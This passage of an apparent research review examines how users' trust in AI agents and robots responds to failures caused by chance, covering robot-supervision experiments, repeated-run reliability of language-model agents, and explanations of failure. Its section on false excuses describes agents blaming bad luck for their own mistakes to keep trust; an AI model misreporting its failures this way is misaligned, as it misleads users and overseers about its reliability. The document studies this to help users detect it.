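Users rarely know exactly how good the agent is, so they also have to allow for what its failures reveal. Take the earlier example of an agent that is equally likely to be good (95 percent success without bad luck) or poor (60 percent), and a user who would succeed 70 percent of the time without bad luck:

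| | No bad luck | Chance spoils 30% |
|---|---|---|
| User's own success rate | 70% | 49% |
| Agent's expected success, before any attempt | 78% | 54% |
| Agent's expected success, after one failure | 64% | 51% |
| Agent's expected success, after two failures in a row | 61% | 48% |

If there is no penalty for switching, the user should take over after one failure in the deterministic environment but only after two in the random one. A user who blames the agent for bad luck steps in too early. But even a user who reasons perfectly will sometimes take over from a good agent after an unlucky start.

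Stepping in can also make things worse. On the frozen lake, a user might think the agent's best move between the two holes is a mistake and steer down instead, which doubles the risk of a fall.

### Supervising a robot among grocery shelves

In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024), college students supervised a simulated robot that picked objects off grocery shelves. The researchers analysed data from 33 of the 39 students they recruited, excluding six who had not paid attention or followed instructions. Each student completed 71 trials, 41 in which the robot's arm had a clear path to the object and 30 in which an obstacle was in the way. In each trial, the robot either tried to collect the object or asked for help. When it tried, the student could let it continue or take over with a joystick.

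A program set the outcome of each attempt at random, with a 97 percent chance of success in simple scenes and 75 percent in complex ones. A success earned 3 points and a failure lost 4. An interruption earned nothing, and helping when the robot asked earned 1 point.

The researchers described the students' behaviour with a hidden Markov model. It assumes that a person's trust is either high or low at any moment, and that nobody can observe this state directly. One set of probabilities gives the chance that the person leaves the robot alone, depending on their trust and the scene. Another gives the chance that trust changes after a trial, depending on what happened. The researchers then searched for the probabilities that best explained the recorded sequences of interruptions. They estimated these chances of leaving the robot alone:

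| | High trust | Low trust |
|---|---|---|
| Simple scene | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Complex scene | 0.94 | 0.43 |

Trust therefore made almost no difference when the task looked easy. An experimenter who watched only simple scenes would hardly notice that a student had lost trust in the robot.

A failure in a simple scene turned high trust into low trust with a probability of 0.71, compared with 0.33 in a complex scene. A success restored trust with a probability of 0.64 in a complex scene, but never in a simple one. This matches the earlier finding that people judge failures at easy tasks more harshly. However, the figures for rare situations are rough, with standard errors of 0.15 for the 0.43 in the table, 0.19 for the 0.71 and 0.27 for the 0.64.

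The model infers trust from interruptions, so using its estimates to explain interruptions could be circular. To check the estimates, the researchers asked students to rate their trust after each cleared shelf. Students who gave higher ratings were more likely to be in the model's high-trust state, although nobody chose the three lowest ratings on the 11-point scale.

Under the takeover rule, students should have left the robot alone. An attempt in a complex scene earned 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average, and an interruption earned none. Interrupting made sense only if the robot's chance of success was below 57 percent. Yet students interrupted 18 percent of its attempts in complex scenes, compared with less than 1 percent in simple ones. Unless they could tell which attempts would fail, they lost an average of 1.25 points per interruption. However, they had to estimate the robot's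 success rate from a few dozen trials, and they were paid a flat $15 regardless of their score.

The same numbers determine when the robot should ask for help. In a complex scene, asking is worth 1 point, while trying is worth 1.25 points multiplied by the chance that the student doesn't take over. The robot should therefore try only if that chance exceeds 80 percent, which requires a probability of about 73 percent that the student's trust is high. The researchers' planning program produced the same threshold. In a second experiment, with 18 students in the analysis, a robot that followed this policy reached a median score of 84, compared with 69 for one that never asked.

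The experiment used complex scenes, which are different from random ones. In these scenes, the obstacle was visible, the task looked harder, and the robot failed more often, all at once. A random draw decided whether the robot failed, but a failure looked like the robot's own clumsiness. Interrupting always earned nothing, so bad luck could not spoil the student's own attempt. The experiment shows that low trust leads to interruptions when failure seems likely, but not whether students would have interrupted a robot whose failures didn't seem to be its fault.

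### Why risky objects attract more interventions

*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) studied people clearing a table with a robot arm. The table held three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Each time the robot reached for an object, the person could let it continue or pick up the object themselves, which earned nothing.

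The researchers treated the task as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard method for planning when part of the situation is hidden. The hidden part here was the person's trust, which the robot estimated from events such as its own successes and the person's interventions. If b is the person's belief that the robot will succeed, the chance that they leave it alone is

S(b × points for success + (1 − b) × points for failure), where S(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

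In this model, b rises with trust. The formula shows why the same loss of confidence matters more for some objects than for others:

| Object | Points if the robot succeeds | Points if it fails | Success rate needed to justify leaving it alone | Interventions when b = 90% | Interventions when b = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0% | 29% | 35% |
| Can | 2 | −4 | 67% | 20% | 60% |
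| Glass | 3 | −9 | 75% | 14% | 86% |

Chen and colleagues fitted the model to data from 222 online participants. Participants intervened less as their trust rose, and the drop was steepest for the glass. However, including trust added three coefficients to the model and improved its fit to participants' choices only slightly (log-likelihood of −153.4, compared with −156.4 without trust).

They then tested two orders of work with 201 online participants, who watched videos, and 20 people who worked with a real robot. In one order, the robot started with the bottles and left the glass until late, so that people could gain confidence first. In the other, it started with the glass. The robot always succeeded in these tests, so every intervention was unnecessary. Starting with the bottles reduced interventions on the glass by 31 percent online and 71 percent with the real robot. Yet average trust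 over the whole task did not differ significantly between the two orders. The order affected whether people trusted the robot when it reached for the glass, which an average over the whole task does not show.

A person may doubt that the robot will succeed because it seems clumsy or because the glass is wet. In the formula, both doubts lower b and lead to more interventions. But a wet glass can also slip out of a person's hand. The experiment's scoring left this out, and including it can change whether the person should take over. Suppose that the robot would succeed 95 percent of the time with a dry glass, and that wetness makes the glass slip in 30 percent of pick-ups, whether by the robot or the person. Leaving the glass to the robot is then worth about −1.0 points on average. The experiment scores intervening as 0, so the person should intervene. But if they also lose 9 points whenever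 the glass slips from their hand, intervening is worth −2.7 points on average, and they should leave it to the robot.

### Random errors and hidden missiles

Daronnat (2021), in *Factors influencing Trust, Reliance, Performance and Cognitive Workload in Human-Agent Collaboration*, measured how much time people spent correcting an agent in a game about shooting down missiles. The agent aimed and the player fired, but the player could take over the aiming at any moment. Counting these takeovers would not show how long each one lasted.

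In one experiment, 30 people, mostly postgraduate students, played with agents that differed in reliability and predictability. When playing alone in simulations, the reliable agents hit about 70 percent of missiles and the unreliable ones about 30 percent. The predictable agents always missed in the same direction, for instance above and to the right of the target, while the unpredictable ones scattered their errors at random. Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring Trust From Users’ Behaviours*, report these averages, with trust on a scale from 1 to 11:

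| Agent | Seconds the player aimed, per 90-second round | Trust | Missiles hit by player and agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable, predictable | 5.3 | 7.8 | 82% |
| Reliable, unpredictable | 10.6 | 6.3 | 72% |
| Unreliable, predictable | 24.2 | 2.2 | 60% |
| Unreliable, unpredictable | 27.7 | 2.2 | 58% |
| No agent | 25.1 | | 64% |

Players spent twice as long correcting the reliable agent when its errors were random, and they trusted it less. With the unreliable agents, players aimed for about as long as they did without any agent, and predictability made no significant difference to trust or correction time.

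Players had good reason to correct random errors more than constant ones. They could learn to adjust for a constant error, but a random one required a new correction each time. The errors also affected only the agent's aim, while the player's stayed exact. A gusty wind would have affected the player's shots too, so taking over would have helped less. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to an agent that errs at random, rather than to a good agent in a random environment.

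In another of Daronnat's experiments, the agent stayed the same and the player's view changed. Ninety-six people played online with an agent that was about 80 percent accurate. They first played with a clear view and later in four conditions that hid part of the screen, in varying order:

| View | Seconds the player aimed | Trust, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 24.0 | 3.5 |
| Moving clouds | 23.7 | 3.8 |
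| Darkness, except around the crosshair | 22.5 | 4.1 |
| Top half hidden | 25.1 | 3.9 |
| Bottom half hidden | 22.3 | 3.6 |

Trust was highest in darkness, contrary to Daronnat's prediction that visual uncertainty would reduce it. The takeover rule may explain this, since darkness made it harder for players to find missiles but did not affect the agent's aim, which made taking over less attractive. However, the comparison with the clear view is weak because everyone played with a clear view first and may have come to trust the agent more with practice.

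The comparison between the two half-hidden screens avoids this problem. Players aimed for 2.8 seconds longer when they could not see the top half, where the missiles appeared, than when they could not see the bottom half, but their trust ratings did not differ significantly. Hiding the top gave players less time to react, which may have made them take over more without changing their opinion of the agent. None of the views made the game more random, since a well-aimed shot worked just as well regardless of what players could see.

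### Driving in the rain

Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, studied takeovers in a setting closer to everyday use. Forty drivers sat in a simulator that drove itself along a motorway for about 15 minutes at a time. They could watch online videos on a tablet but remained responsible for safety, and could switch off the automation at any time.

The weather was sunny on the low-risk drive. On the high-risk drive, it rained heavily and drivers could not see far, the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times, and drivers believed that half their pay depended on their performance. These were the average results:

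| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Manual takeovers per drive | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Share of time spent looking at the tablet | 42% | 27% |

Trust and reliance changed in the same direction, and all three differences were large. But the experiment cannot show how much of the change came from the rain. Drivers could reasonably treat the swerves as the car's own mistakes, and the two extra takeovers per drive might all have been reactions to the swerves. The threat to their pay also gave drivers more to lose.

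Everyone took the low-risk drive first. Ebinger and colleagues argue that this should have worked against their result, because people usually come to trust automation more as they use it. But they also told drivers that each drive used a different version of the system, so a driver who saw the car swerve in the rain could conclude that the new version was worse, even if the old one might have had the same trouble.

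On a third drive, the car twice swerved strongly towards the next lane, for about 20 seconds each time. This happened early in the drive for half of the drivers and late for the other half. Trust fell immediately, by an average of 31 percent in the early group and 35 percent in the late group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the early group, trust recovered fully over the rest of the drive. That recovery depended on the car working reliably again, and even a good agent cannot work reliably in a random environment.

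### Why trust and takeovers can come apart

Trust alone does not determine whether people take over, so researchers need to measure the two separately. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, averaged published correlations between people's trust in automation and their use of it. The average was 0.15, so trust accounted for only about 2 percent of the differences in use. Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, likewise conclude that people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more.

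Daronnat's experiments help to explain why the correlations vary so much. The correlation between trust and correction time was −0.80 in the experiment with five agents, including one that never missed, but only −0.31 in the experiment with a single agent. People trust good agents more and correct them less, so trust and correction time are strongly correlated when agents differ greatly in quality. Other causes of takeovers have more influence when everyone works with the same agent. Experiments on random environments resemble the single-agent experiment because they have to keep the agent's quality constant.

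One such cause is workload. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan and Srivastava, 2024), 11 students supervised the grocery robot while following a moving ball with a computer mouse. In complex scenes, students interrupted the robot less often when they trusted it more and when they were more engaged in following the ball. The study's fitted equation predicts that a student with a trust rating of 7 out of 10 would interrupt 9 percent of attempts after scoring 90 percent on the ball task and 18 percent after scoring 70 percent. A fall in trust from 7 to 3 would have the same effect as that 20-point fall in score. These figures are rough because only 11 students took part, but they show how a busy user can leave an agent alone without trusting it much.

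In the same experiment, whenever students switched from the ball task to interrupt the robot, their score on the ball task fell below the 75 percent they needed to earn points for it. A user with no other task wouldn't have this disadvantage, and so might step in more often at the same level of trust.

Self-confidence matters because people who take over must rely on their own ability. In one of Patton's experiments, about 150 undergraduates matched package codes while also dispatching trucks as they filled up. An alert told them when a truck was full, and it was right for 13 of 15 trucks. The students chose twice whether to have it on. Compared with the other students, those who never used it rated their self-confidence further above their trust in the alert. The students gave these ratings after making their choices, so some may have adjusted the ratings to fit.

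When Patton made the codes harder to match, students' accuracy fell from 93 to 81 percent on the codes and from 63 to 57 percent on the trucks. Their self-confidence in dispatching trucks did not fall significantly, and they used the alert about as often as before. Self-confidence that doesn't fall with accuracy could cause trouble in a random environment. In the example at the start of this section, a user who notices that noise has lowered the agent's success rate, but still expects to succeed 80 percent of the time, will take over and do worse.

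Taking over can also keep users from discovering this mistake, because they don't see what the agent would have done. In Mangalindan and Srivastava's fitted model, a student's trust rating of 7 is expected to drop to about 6.0 after the student sees the robot fail in a complex scene, and to 6.3 after the student interrupts it, even without seeing it fail. If users of a good agent respond in the same way, a few unlucky results could lead them to take over, and doing so could make them more likely to take over again.

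## Does it help if the agent explains what was chance?

If an agent tells users which failures were bad luck, their trust should, in theory, move closer to what the agent deserves. But explanations have had mixed effects in experiments, and researchers have rarely tested them on failures that chance really caused. An agent could also blame chance for its own mistakes.

### What an agent can report

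In the earlier example of a good and a poor agent, a user who ignores chance loses far too much trust after one unlucky failure. When chance spoils 30 percent of attempts, knowing the odds prevents about two thirds of that loss, and knowing that chance caused this failure prevents the rest. If the agent's own choice caused the failure, an honest report should produce the full loss of trust, so a good explanation will sometimes reduce trust.

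| What the agent reports | Mistake it should correct | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| The odds, in advance | Taking bad luck for bad choices, or a run of it for a breakdown | Very little with chance failures |
| Its intended action, beside what happened | Blaming the steering for a slip | Luo and colleagues displayed it to every passenger, so its own effect is unknown |
| Its confidence | Expecting success when nobody could be sure of it | Which displays clinicians say they prefer |
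| The cause, afterwards | Blaming the agent for its surroundings, or the reverse | Trust and blame, mostly after failures that were the robot's own |

Researchers do not appear to have tested a good agent by giving some users the odds and withholding them from others. There is some evidence against having an agent promise to do better. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) cites work by Nesset and colleagues in which a robot promised to improve and then failed again. Trust fell further than when the robot did not respond to its failure. An agent on slippery ice cannot keep such a promise, because it may slip even when it steers well.

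Displaying the intended action lets a user see that the agent steered right but slid down. If the display comes before the move, the user can also judge the choice before knowing the outcome. But the display does not always identify the cause, so passengers in the simulated car also needed a message explaining it.

### Two reasons for low confidence

An agent's confidence is calibrated if about 80 percent of the attempts it rates at 80 percent succeed. But the user also needs to know why the agent is unsure, which a calibrated figure doesn't show. An agent might be only 80 percent sure of crossing the lake because the ice is slippery, or because it does not know where the holes are. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric, meaning that more knowledge would not remove it, and the second epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge.

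LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, asked 136 US clinicians who prescribe medicines about this difference. In one scenario, an AI system passed a case to a clinician because the evidence did not clearly favour any treatment. In the other, it did so because it had seen too few similar cases. The clinicians chose what the system should display:

| Preferred display | No clearly best treatment | Too few similar cases |
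|---|---|---|
| Competing options with confidence scores | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| Clinical data only, with no recommendation | 15.3% | 46.9% |

Most clinicians still wanted the system's analysis when the uncertainty was irreducible. Far more wanted it to abstain when the uncertainty came from gaps in the system's knowledge, though not a majority. Some clinicians, 22.7 percent, said they would review both cases in the same way.

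Clinicians also cared whether the confidence figures were reliable. They rated two systems against one that never referred cases to a clinician, on a scale from 1 (much worse for patient safety) to 5 (much better). The system that used calibrated confidence to decide which cases to refer scored 3.71, and the one that used uncalibrated confidence scored 2.06.

Stating low confidence in advance may also shift blame. In two further scenarios, a clinician reviewed and agreed with the AI's prescription, and the patient then had a serious reaction. Respondents held the clinician slightly more responsible (by 0.16 points on a scale from 0 to 5) if the AI had reported low confidence. An agent that always reported low confidence would have an excuse for every failure, which is another reason to check its stated confidence against its results.

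These answers are preferences about imagined cases, and most came from clinicians in one hospital system. LaRocco and colleagues did not measure whether either display changed trust after a bad outcome.

### Blaming the robot or something else

The largest of these experiments on causal accounts is Zhang (2021), in *Sorry, It Was My Fault*. Students watched videos in which a small humanoid robot answered questions about a prescription and made a mistake. The robot then apologised and blamed itself, apologised and blamed something else, denied responsibility or made no response. The analysis used 743 observations from 291 students, who each watched up to three of the thirteen versions. These were the average ratings, adjusted for differences between participants:

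| Robot's response | Trust in its competence, from 1 to 11 | Trust in its integrity, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Apology, blaming itself | 7.69 | 4.71 |
| Apology, blaming something else | 7.60 | 4.53 |
| Denial | 7.27 | 4.25 |
| No response | 7.56 | 4.64 |

The two apologies did not differ significantly on either measure, and both produced scores close to those for no response. Denial reduced trust in the robot's integrity compared with no response, but the difference in trust in its competence could be due to chance.

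According to attribution theory, an account of a failure should work by changing what people believe caused it. The accounts in Zhang's experiment did not change this belief. Students who heard a denial were no more likely to blame something outside the robot than students who heard nothing (p = .79). The robot had given wrong answers and nothing visible had interfered with it, so students had little reason to believe an excuse. In the simulated car, passengers could easily believe in a traffic jam, and the announced cause made a large difference.

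Students trusted the robot more if they thought the cause was temporary, although this belief explained only about 8 percent of the variation in trust. Chance is hard to classify as temporary or lasting, because each slip on ice is over in a moment but the ice stays slippery.

The poor result for denial is a problem for agents that truthfully report bad luck. *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022), which covers human–robot interaction, defines a denial as rejecting blame while giving one or more external reasons. A true report that the agent steered correctly and the ice made it slip fits this definition, and users who cannot see the ice may take it for an excuse. Apologising instead does not reliably repair trust. *Having The Right Attitude* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022) reviews three earlier experiments in which a robot's apology repaired trust and three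 in which it did not.

People may need less persuading when they can perceive the disturbance themselves. Hsiung (2019), in *Attribution Biases and Trust Development in Physical Human-Machine Coordination*, tested this with 26 people, but they worked in pairs with each other, not with a machine. Each pair carried a box containing bricks and a cup of water as quickly and steadily as they could. For seven of the thirteen pairs, a warning tone sounded during two of the four trials, and both people had to stand still until it ended. Hsiung then told every pair that they had not won the prize.

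Hsiung expected the tone to make people blame their partner more and trust them less, but found no significant effect on either. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average blame rating for the partner was 2.83 with the tone and 2.30 without it. This gap of 0.53 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.67. Trust in the partner rose by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale in both groups. People who heard the tone blamed the tone (3.17) about as much as themselves (3.46).

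Ideally, a user who recognises bad luck would respond this way. But the sample is far too small to rule out a moderate effect, and the tone was an unusually obvious disturbance. Everyone knew about it beforehand, and only six of the 14 people who heard it reported being surprised the first time.

### Robots that fail repeatedly and admit it

A user in a random environment will hear the same kind of explanation many times. Tabatabaei and colleagues had 54 people each solve six puzzles with a robot arm, which failed during the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. Each time, it either froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to grip one. The same failure recurred for 18 participants, while the other 36 saw a different failure each time.

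The robot's response to a failure also varied between carrying on as if nothing had happened, apologising because something might have gone wrong, and naming the exact failure and apologising. Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 6.66 before any failure to 5.69 after the first. Later failures did not reduce it significantly further, and trust did not differ significantly between repeated and varied failures. Participants rated the robot as less intelligent when the second failure differed from the first, but this difference had disappeared by the third failure.

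Acknowledging the failure raised trust after the robot misplaced or failed to grip a piece, but not after it froze. The vague apology worked about as well as the exact one, even though the robot corrected its own mistake after the exact apology and left the participant to correct it after the vague one. Participants may have cared more that the robot had noticed the problem than that it knew the cause.

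Every exact explanation described a fault of the robot's, such as not closing its gripper, so the experiment does not show how people would respond to repeated reports of bad luck. The researchers also warned all participants that the robot might make minor errors, and the robot successfully completed a puzzle between failures. A good agent on very slippery ice would have fewer successes to support its explanations.

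Whether an explanation helps may also depend on the stakes. *Exploring the Impact of Fault Justification in Human-Robot Trust* (Correia, Guerra and colleagues, 2018) found that a robot could reduce the loss of trust by justifying a technical failure, but only when the consequences were less severe.

### When the excuse is false

The main difficulty is that attributing an agent's errors to its surroundings can preserve trust even when the explanation is false. Luo and colleagues' suggestion to present some sensor errors as external carries this risk. A car that reported every sensor error as a traffic jam might keep its passengers' trust while its sensors got worse. An explanation should therefore help people match their trust to the agent's reliability, which sometimes means trusting it less.

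People do not always penalise an account that they can see is false. In *I think you are doing a bad job!* (van der Hoorn, Neerincx and de Graaf, 2021), 60 people each played a counting game with a humanoid robot. The game always ranked the team sixth, and a screen showed which partner had scored worse. The robot then blamed either itself or the participant, and for half of the participants this contradicted the screen.

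Participants rated the robot's character as more trustworthy when it blamed itself (p = .005), and they were also more willing to work with it. Whether the blame was correct did not significantly affect the character ratings (p = .487). Neither the target of the blame nor its correctness significantly affected trust in the robot's performance.

The study by van der Hoorn and colleagues had only 15 people in each group, so it could have missed a moderate effect of whether the robot's account was true. They also suggest that participants may have found false blame amusing in a game with little at stake. The result shows that a robot can gain from an inaccurate account, but it does not directly show that people accept false reports of bad luck, because the robot never blamed its surroundings. A robot that apologised for every slip might seem likeable but give its user too low an opinion of its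 steering.

A false account can hurt whoever gives it if the truth comes out. Zhang cites 2004 research on job applicants by Kim and colleagues, in which apologies and especially denials backfired when the facts contradicted them. But this risk protects users only if they eventually learn the facts.

Trust ratings alone cannot show whether an explanation has helped. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured both trust and judgement. Thirty people assessed plans that a language model had written for a robot moving balls between rooms. Half of the plans were wrong. On average, participants judged 1.52 out of two plans correctly without explanations and 1.76 with them, but their trust in the planner did not differ significantly.

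With explanations, participants' judgement was better and their trust was unchanged, which could be a good result for a planner that is wrong half the time. However, the explanations stated whether each plan was correct, and participants saw them before accepting or rejecting it. Without explanations, they decided before learning the answer. The improvement may therefore show little more than that people can use the answer when they have it. In another version, participants could ask the model to revise part of a plan, and their trust was slightly higher and their judgement slightly worse than with the basic planner. Neither difference was statistically significant, but Chen and colleagues suggest that the chance to revise a plan may encourage overtrust.

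### How a user could check the account

Bayes' rule shows how much weight an excuse deserves. Suppose again that chance spoils 30 percent of attempts, and that the user thinks the agent equally likely to be good or poor. After a failure that the agent blames on chance, the user's belief should depend on how honest such agents are:

| How agents explain their own mistakes | Belief that the agent is good after it blames chance |
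|---|---|
| They always admit them | 50% |
| They blame chance for half of them | 42% |
| They always blame chance | 37% |

If agents always blame chance, the excuse contains no information and should not change the user's belief about the agent. If only poor agents make false excuses, the user's belief that the agent is good should fall to 34 percent, which is lower than if the agent had said nothing.

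A user who believes every excuse can badly misjudge an agent. With the poor agent, they would count the 42 percent of attempts that succeed as evidence in its favour and ignore the rest. After 20 attempts with average luck, they would be 98 percent sure that it was good.

This user could discover the problem by counting how often the agent blames chance. In 20 attempts, an honest agent would do so about six times, while a poor agent that always blamed chance for its failures would do so about 12 times. An honest agent would have bad luck 12 or more times in only about one of every 200 series of 20 attempts. The check is weaker against an agent that hides only half of its mistakes. That agent would blame chance about nine times, and an honest agent would do so at least that often in 11 percent of series. The user must also learn the true odds of bad luck from another source, because an agent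 that invents excuses could exaggerate those odds to match its excuses.

Other checks require records that the agent cannot change. A log of its commands, recorded before each result, would show whether it had tried to go right when it slid down. A separate traffic service could confirm a jam, and the results of other agents at the same junction could show whether the road was blocked. These checks are easier if the agent gives a specific cause, such as a closed road, rather than only mentioning difficult conditions.

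An agent can truthfully blame bad luck while leaving out its own bad choice. For example, an agent that walks beside a hole when a safer route exists may fall because it slips, but it chose to take that risk. A complete explanation would include the risk the agent accepted and its reason for accepting it. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) found in a simulated military mission that users may not welcome that information.

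In that experiment, 44 students followed a human or robot guide through an area with hidden explosives, and one went off a few metres ahead of them. On one mission, the guide explained that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. On the other, it explained that it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Students rated the guide on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Quality and explanation | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
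|---|---|---|---|
| Ability, weak sensor | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Ability, quickest route | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence, weak sensor | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Benevolence, quickest route | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |

Students' ratings of the guide's benevolence recovered fully after it admitted a weak sensor but fell further after it admitted a deliberate risk. The results were similar for human and robot guides. Every guide gave an explanation, so some of the recovery might have happened without one, but this cannot account for why the two explanations had different effects.

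The students had some reason to object, since the guide had risked their safety to save time. But in a random environment, even the best policy often involves some risk. An agent that honestly explains this may lose more goodwill than one that blames a faulty sensor.

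## Do these findings hold for language-model agents?

Most of the evidence comes from simulated cars, robots and forecasting algorithms. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, such as running a search, editing code or paying for a flight, receives the result and then chooses again. No published study appears to have varied the randomness of such an agent's task environment and measured the effect on users' trust, so applying the earlier findings to these agents is extrapolation. Users may well make similar mistakes, because it is even harder to tell bad luck from bad choices with these agents.

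### Two sources of randomness

On the frozen lake, an agent with a fixed rule steers the same way whenever it reaches the same square. A language model often acts differently in the same situation, because it gives each possible next word or word fragment a probability and then usually draws one at random. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that one different draw can lead to a different search or code edit, which then changes the steps that follow. The agent's surroundings also vary, as when prices change, pages time out or other customers take the last seat.

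Developers can try to make a model's random draws repeatable by fixing their starting point, called the seed, but this often fails when another company runs the model. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), researchers sent the same request 50 times with the same seed. The first three replies each contained a different program, and only 18 of the 50 programs were fully correct. *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026) reports that whole agents vary too. An unchanged financial research agent answered the same 18 questions seven times and met between 105 and 123 of 149 marking criteria in each run.

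*DynamicMCPBench* (2026) repeated 246 recorded sequences of actions on live online services, without the model, to observe the environment alone. When a result differed from the recording, the service had almost always worked normally but returned something new. A user would find such a change hard to notice because no error message appears.

Visible errors in the environment can greatly reduce an agent's success. *WAREX* (2025) reports that when researchers added network errors to three sets of web tasks, success fell from 12.4 to 3.7 percent on the first set, from 17.0 to 4.5 percent on the second and from 42 to 2 percent on the third. An improved version of the agent brought success on the third set back to 41 percent despite the errors, but did not help on the second. The agents had not caused the errors, but some of the failures were avoidable, so a user could reasonably blame the agent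 for those.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in their position paper *“LLM Agent Performance” Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* that when search results and tools vary between runs, a wrong result alone doesn't show that the model is at fault. They want researchers who compare models to use environments that can be held fixed or replayed.

### Splitting the variation with repeated runs

Replaying a recorded environment also lets researchers measure how much of the variation in an agent's results comes from the environment and how much comes from the model. For example, a researcher could record five snapshots of the travel websites an agent uses, including their prices, free seats and faults, and have the agent try to book the same trip ten times on each. Only the model's behaviour varies within a snapshot, while differences between snapshots come from the environment.

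If p is the success rate on a snapshot, the law of total variance says that

total variance = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p.

The first term is the variation within snapshots and the second is the variation between them. Here are invented results for three agents:

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes on snapshot 1 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Snapshot 2 | 8 | 10 | 9 |
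| Snapshot 3 | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| Snapshot 4 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Snapshot 5 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Overall success rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Variance within snapshots | 0.16 | 0 | 0.116 |
| Variance between snapshots | 0 | 0.16 | 0.044 |
| Share of variance from the surroundings | 0% | 100% | 28% |
| Chance that an immediate retry works after a failure | 80% | 0% | 58% |

All three agents succeed equally often, but a user would experience them very differently. After a failure, agent A probably succeeds on the next try, but agent B keeps failing until the websites change, so a user who tries it four times in one evening may conclude that it is useless.

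Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, calls the environment's share of the variance the "luck share" and estimates it from eight sets of tool faults with eight runs on each. The purpose was to improve how agents learn, and no human users took part. Because an agent may act differently on every run, Sakib tied each fault to a particular tool, the record the agent requests and the number of times it has requested it, rather than replaying faults in their original order. Even on equally hard snapshots, success rates from ten runs each would rarely be identical. Sakib's method corrects for this, which lowers the luck share for agent C from 28 to 25 percent.

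Researchers can keep the environment constant more simply by building it themselves. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) presents ten artificial websites that always respond the same way to the same actions, so the model is the main source of variation.

An agent can still be at fault when the luck share is high. Agent B may fail on snapshot 5 because the airline's site is down, or because the agent gives up after a time-out when a second click would have worked. Running a different agent on the same snapshot would help to distinguish these causes. Ordinary users cannot make such comparisons, because they see only one run and the web has changed by the time they try again.

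### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Developers often run an agent several times on each task and report either how often it succeeds at least once or how often it succeeds every time. For an agent that succeeds in 90 percent of independent attempts, the two figures soon move far apart:

| Attempts (k) | At least one success, 1 − 0.1^k | Success every time, 0.9^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
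| 3 | 99.9% | 73% |
| 5 | 99.999% | 59% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 35% |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 12% |

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) describes the first measure as showing whether an agent that fails a task can succeed by retrying, and the second as showing whether its success is reproducible. A programmer who can test each draft and discard the bad ones may care mostly about the first. Someone who lets an agent make purchases needs the second, because a later success does not undo a wrong payment. They will trust the agent too much if they rely on the first.

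The gap between solving a task once and solving it every time is large for current models. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports results on 507 business tasks, with 20 attempts at each. Kimi-K3 solved 94 percent of the tasks at least once, but its estimated chance of solving a task 20 times out of 20 averaged only 18 percent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58 percent of single attempts, and its estimated chance of succeeding 20 times out of 20 was 47 percent. If it had a 58 percent chance on every task, it would succeed all 20 times on only about one task in 50,000. Its successes must therefore be concentrated in tasks that it almost always solves, and a user could learn which tasks those are.

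These figures do not separate the model's randomness from the environment's. *Bank-World* (2026), a set of banking tasks, also warns that the "every time" figure predicts future attempts only if the attempts are independent and conditions stay fixed. On the live web, a single outage can spoil several attempts in a row.

Small failure rates also compound within one task. *Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that finds a supplier, compares prices, asks about changes to the product, negotiates, pays and checks the delivery. If each of these six steps succeeds 90 percent of the time, the whole task succeeds 53 percent of the time (0.9^6). This is a position paper, which argues that agents need more deterministic surroundings but does not measure how often real steps fail. The calculation also assumes that steps fail independently and that the agent never retries.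 With one independent retry per step, the task would succeed 94 percent of the time.

Ding and Wang measure how often a service gives a correct response, which differs from determinism as defined for the frozen lake. A website that always shows the same wrong price would score zero on their measure, although it is perfectly predictable.

### Plausible plans and unwanted emails

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) is the largest controlled study of trust in these agents. An assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model now several generations old, wrote a plan for each of six everyday tasks and then carried it out in a simulation. The study divided its 248 participants into four groups. One group could edit the plan, another could correct or replace the assistant's actions, a third could do both, and the fourth could do neither.

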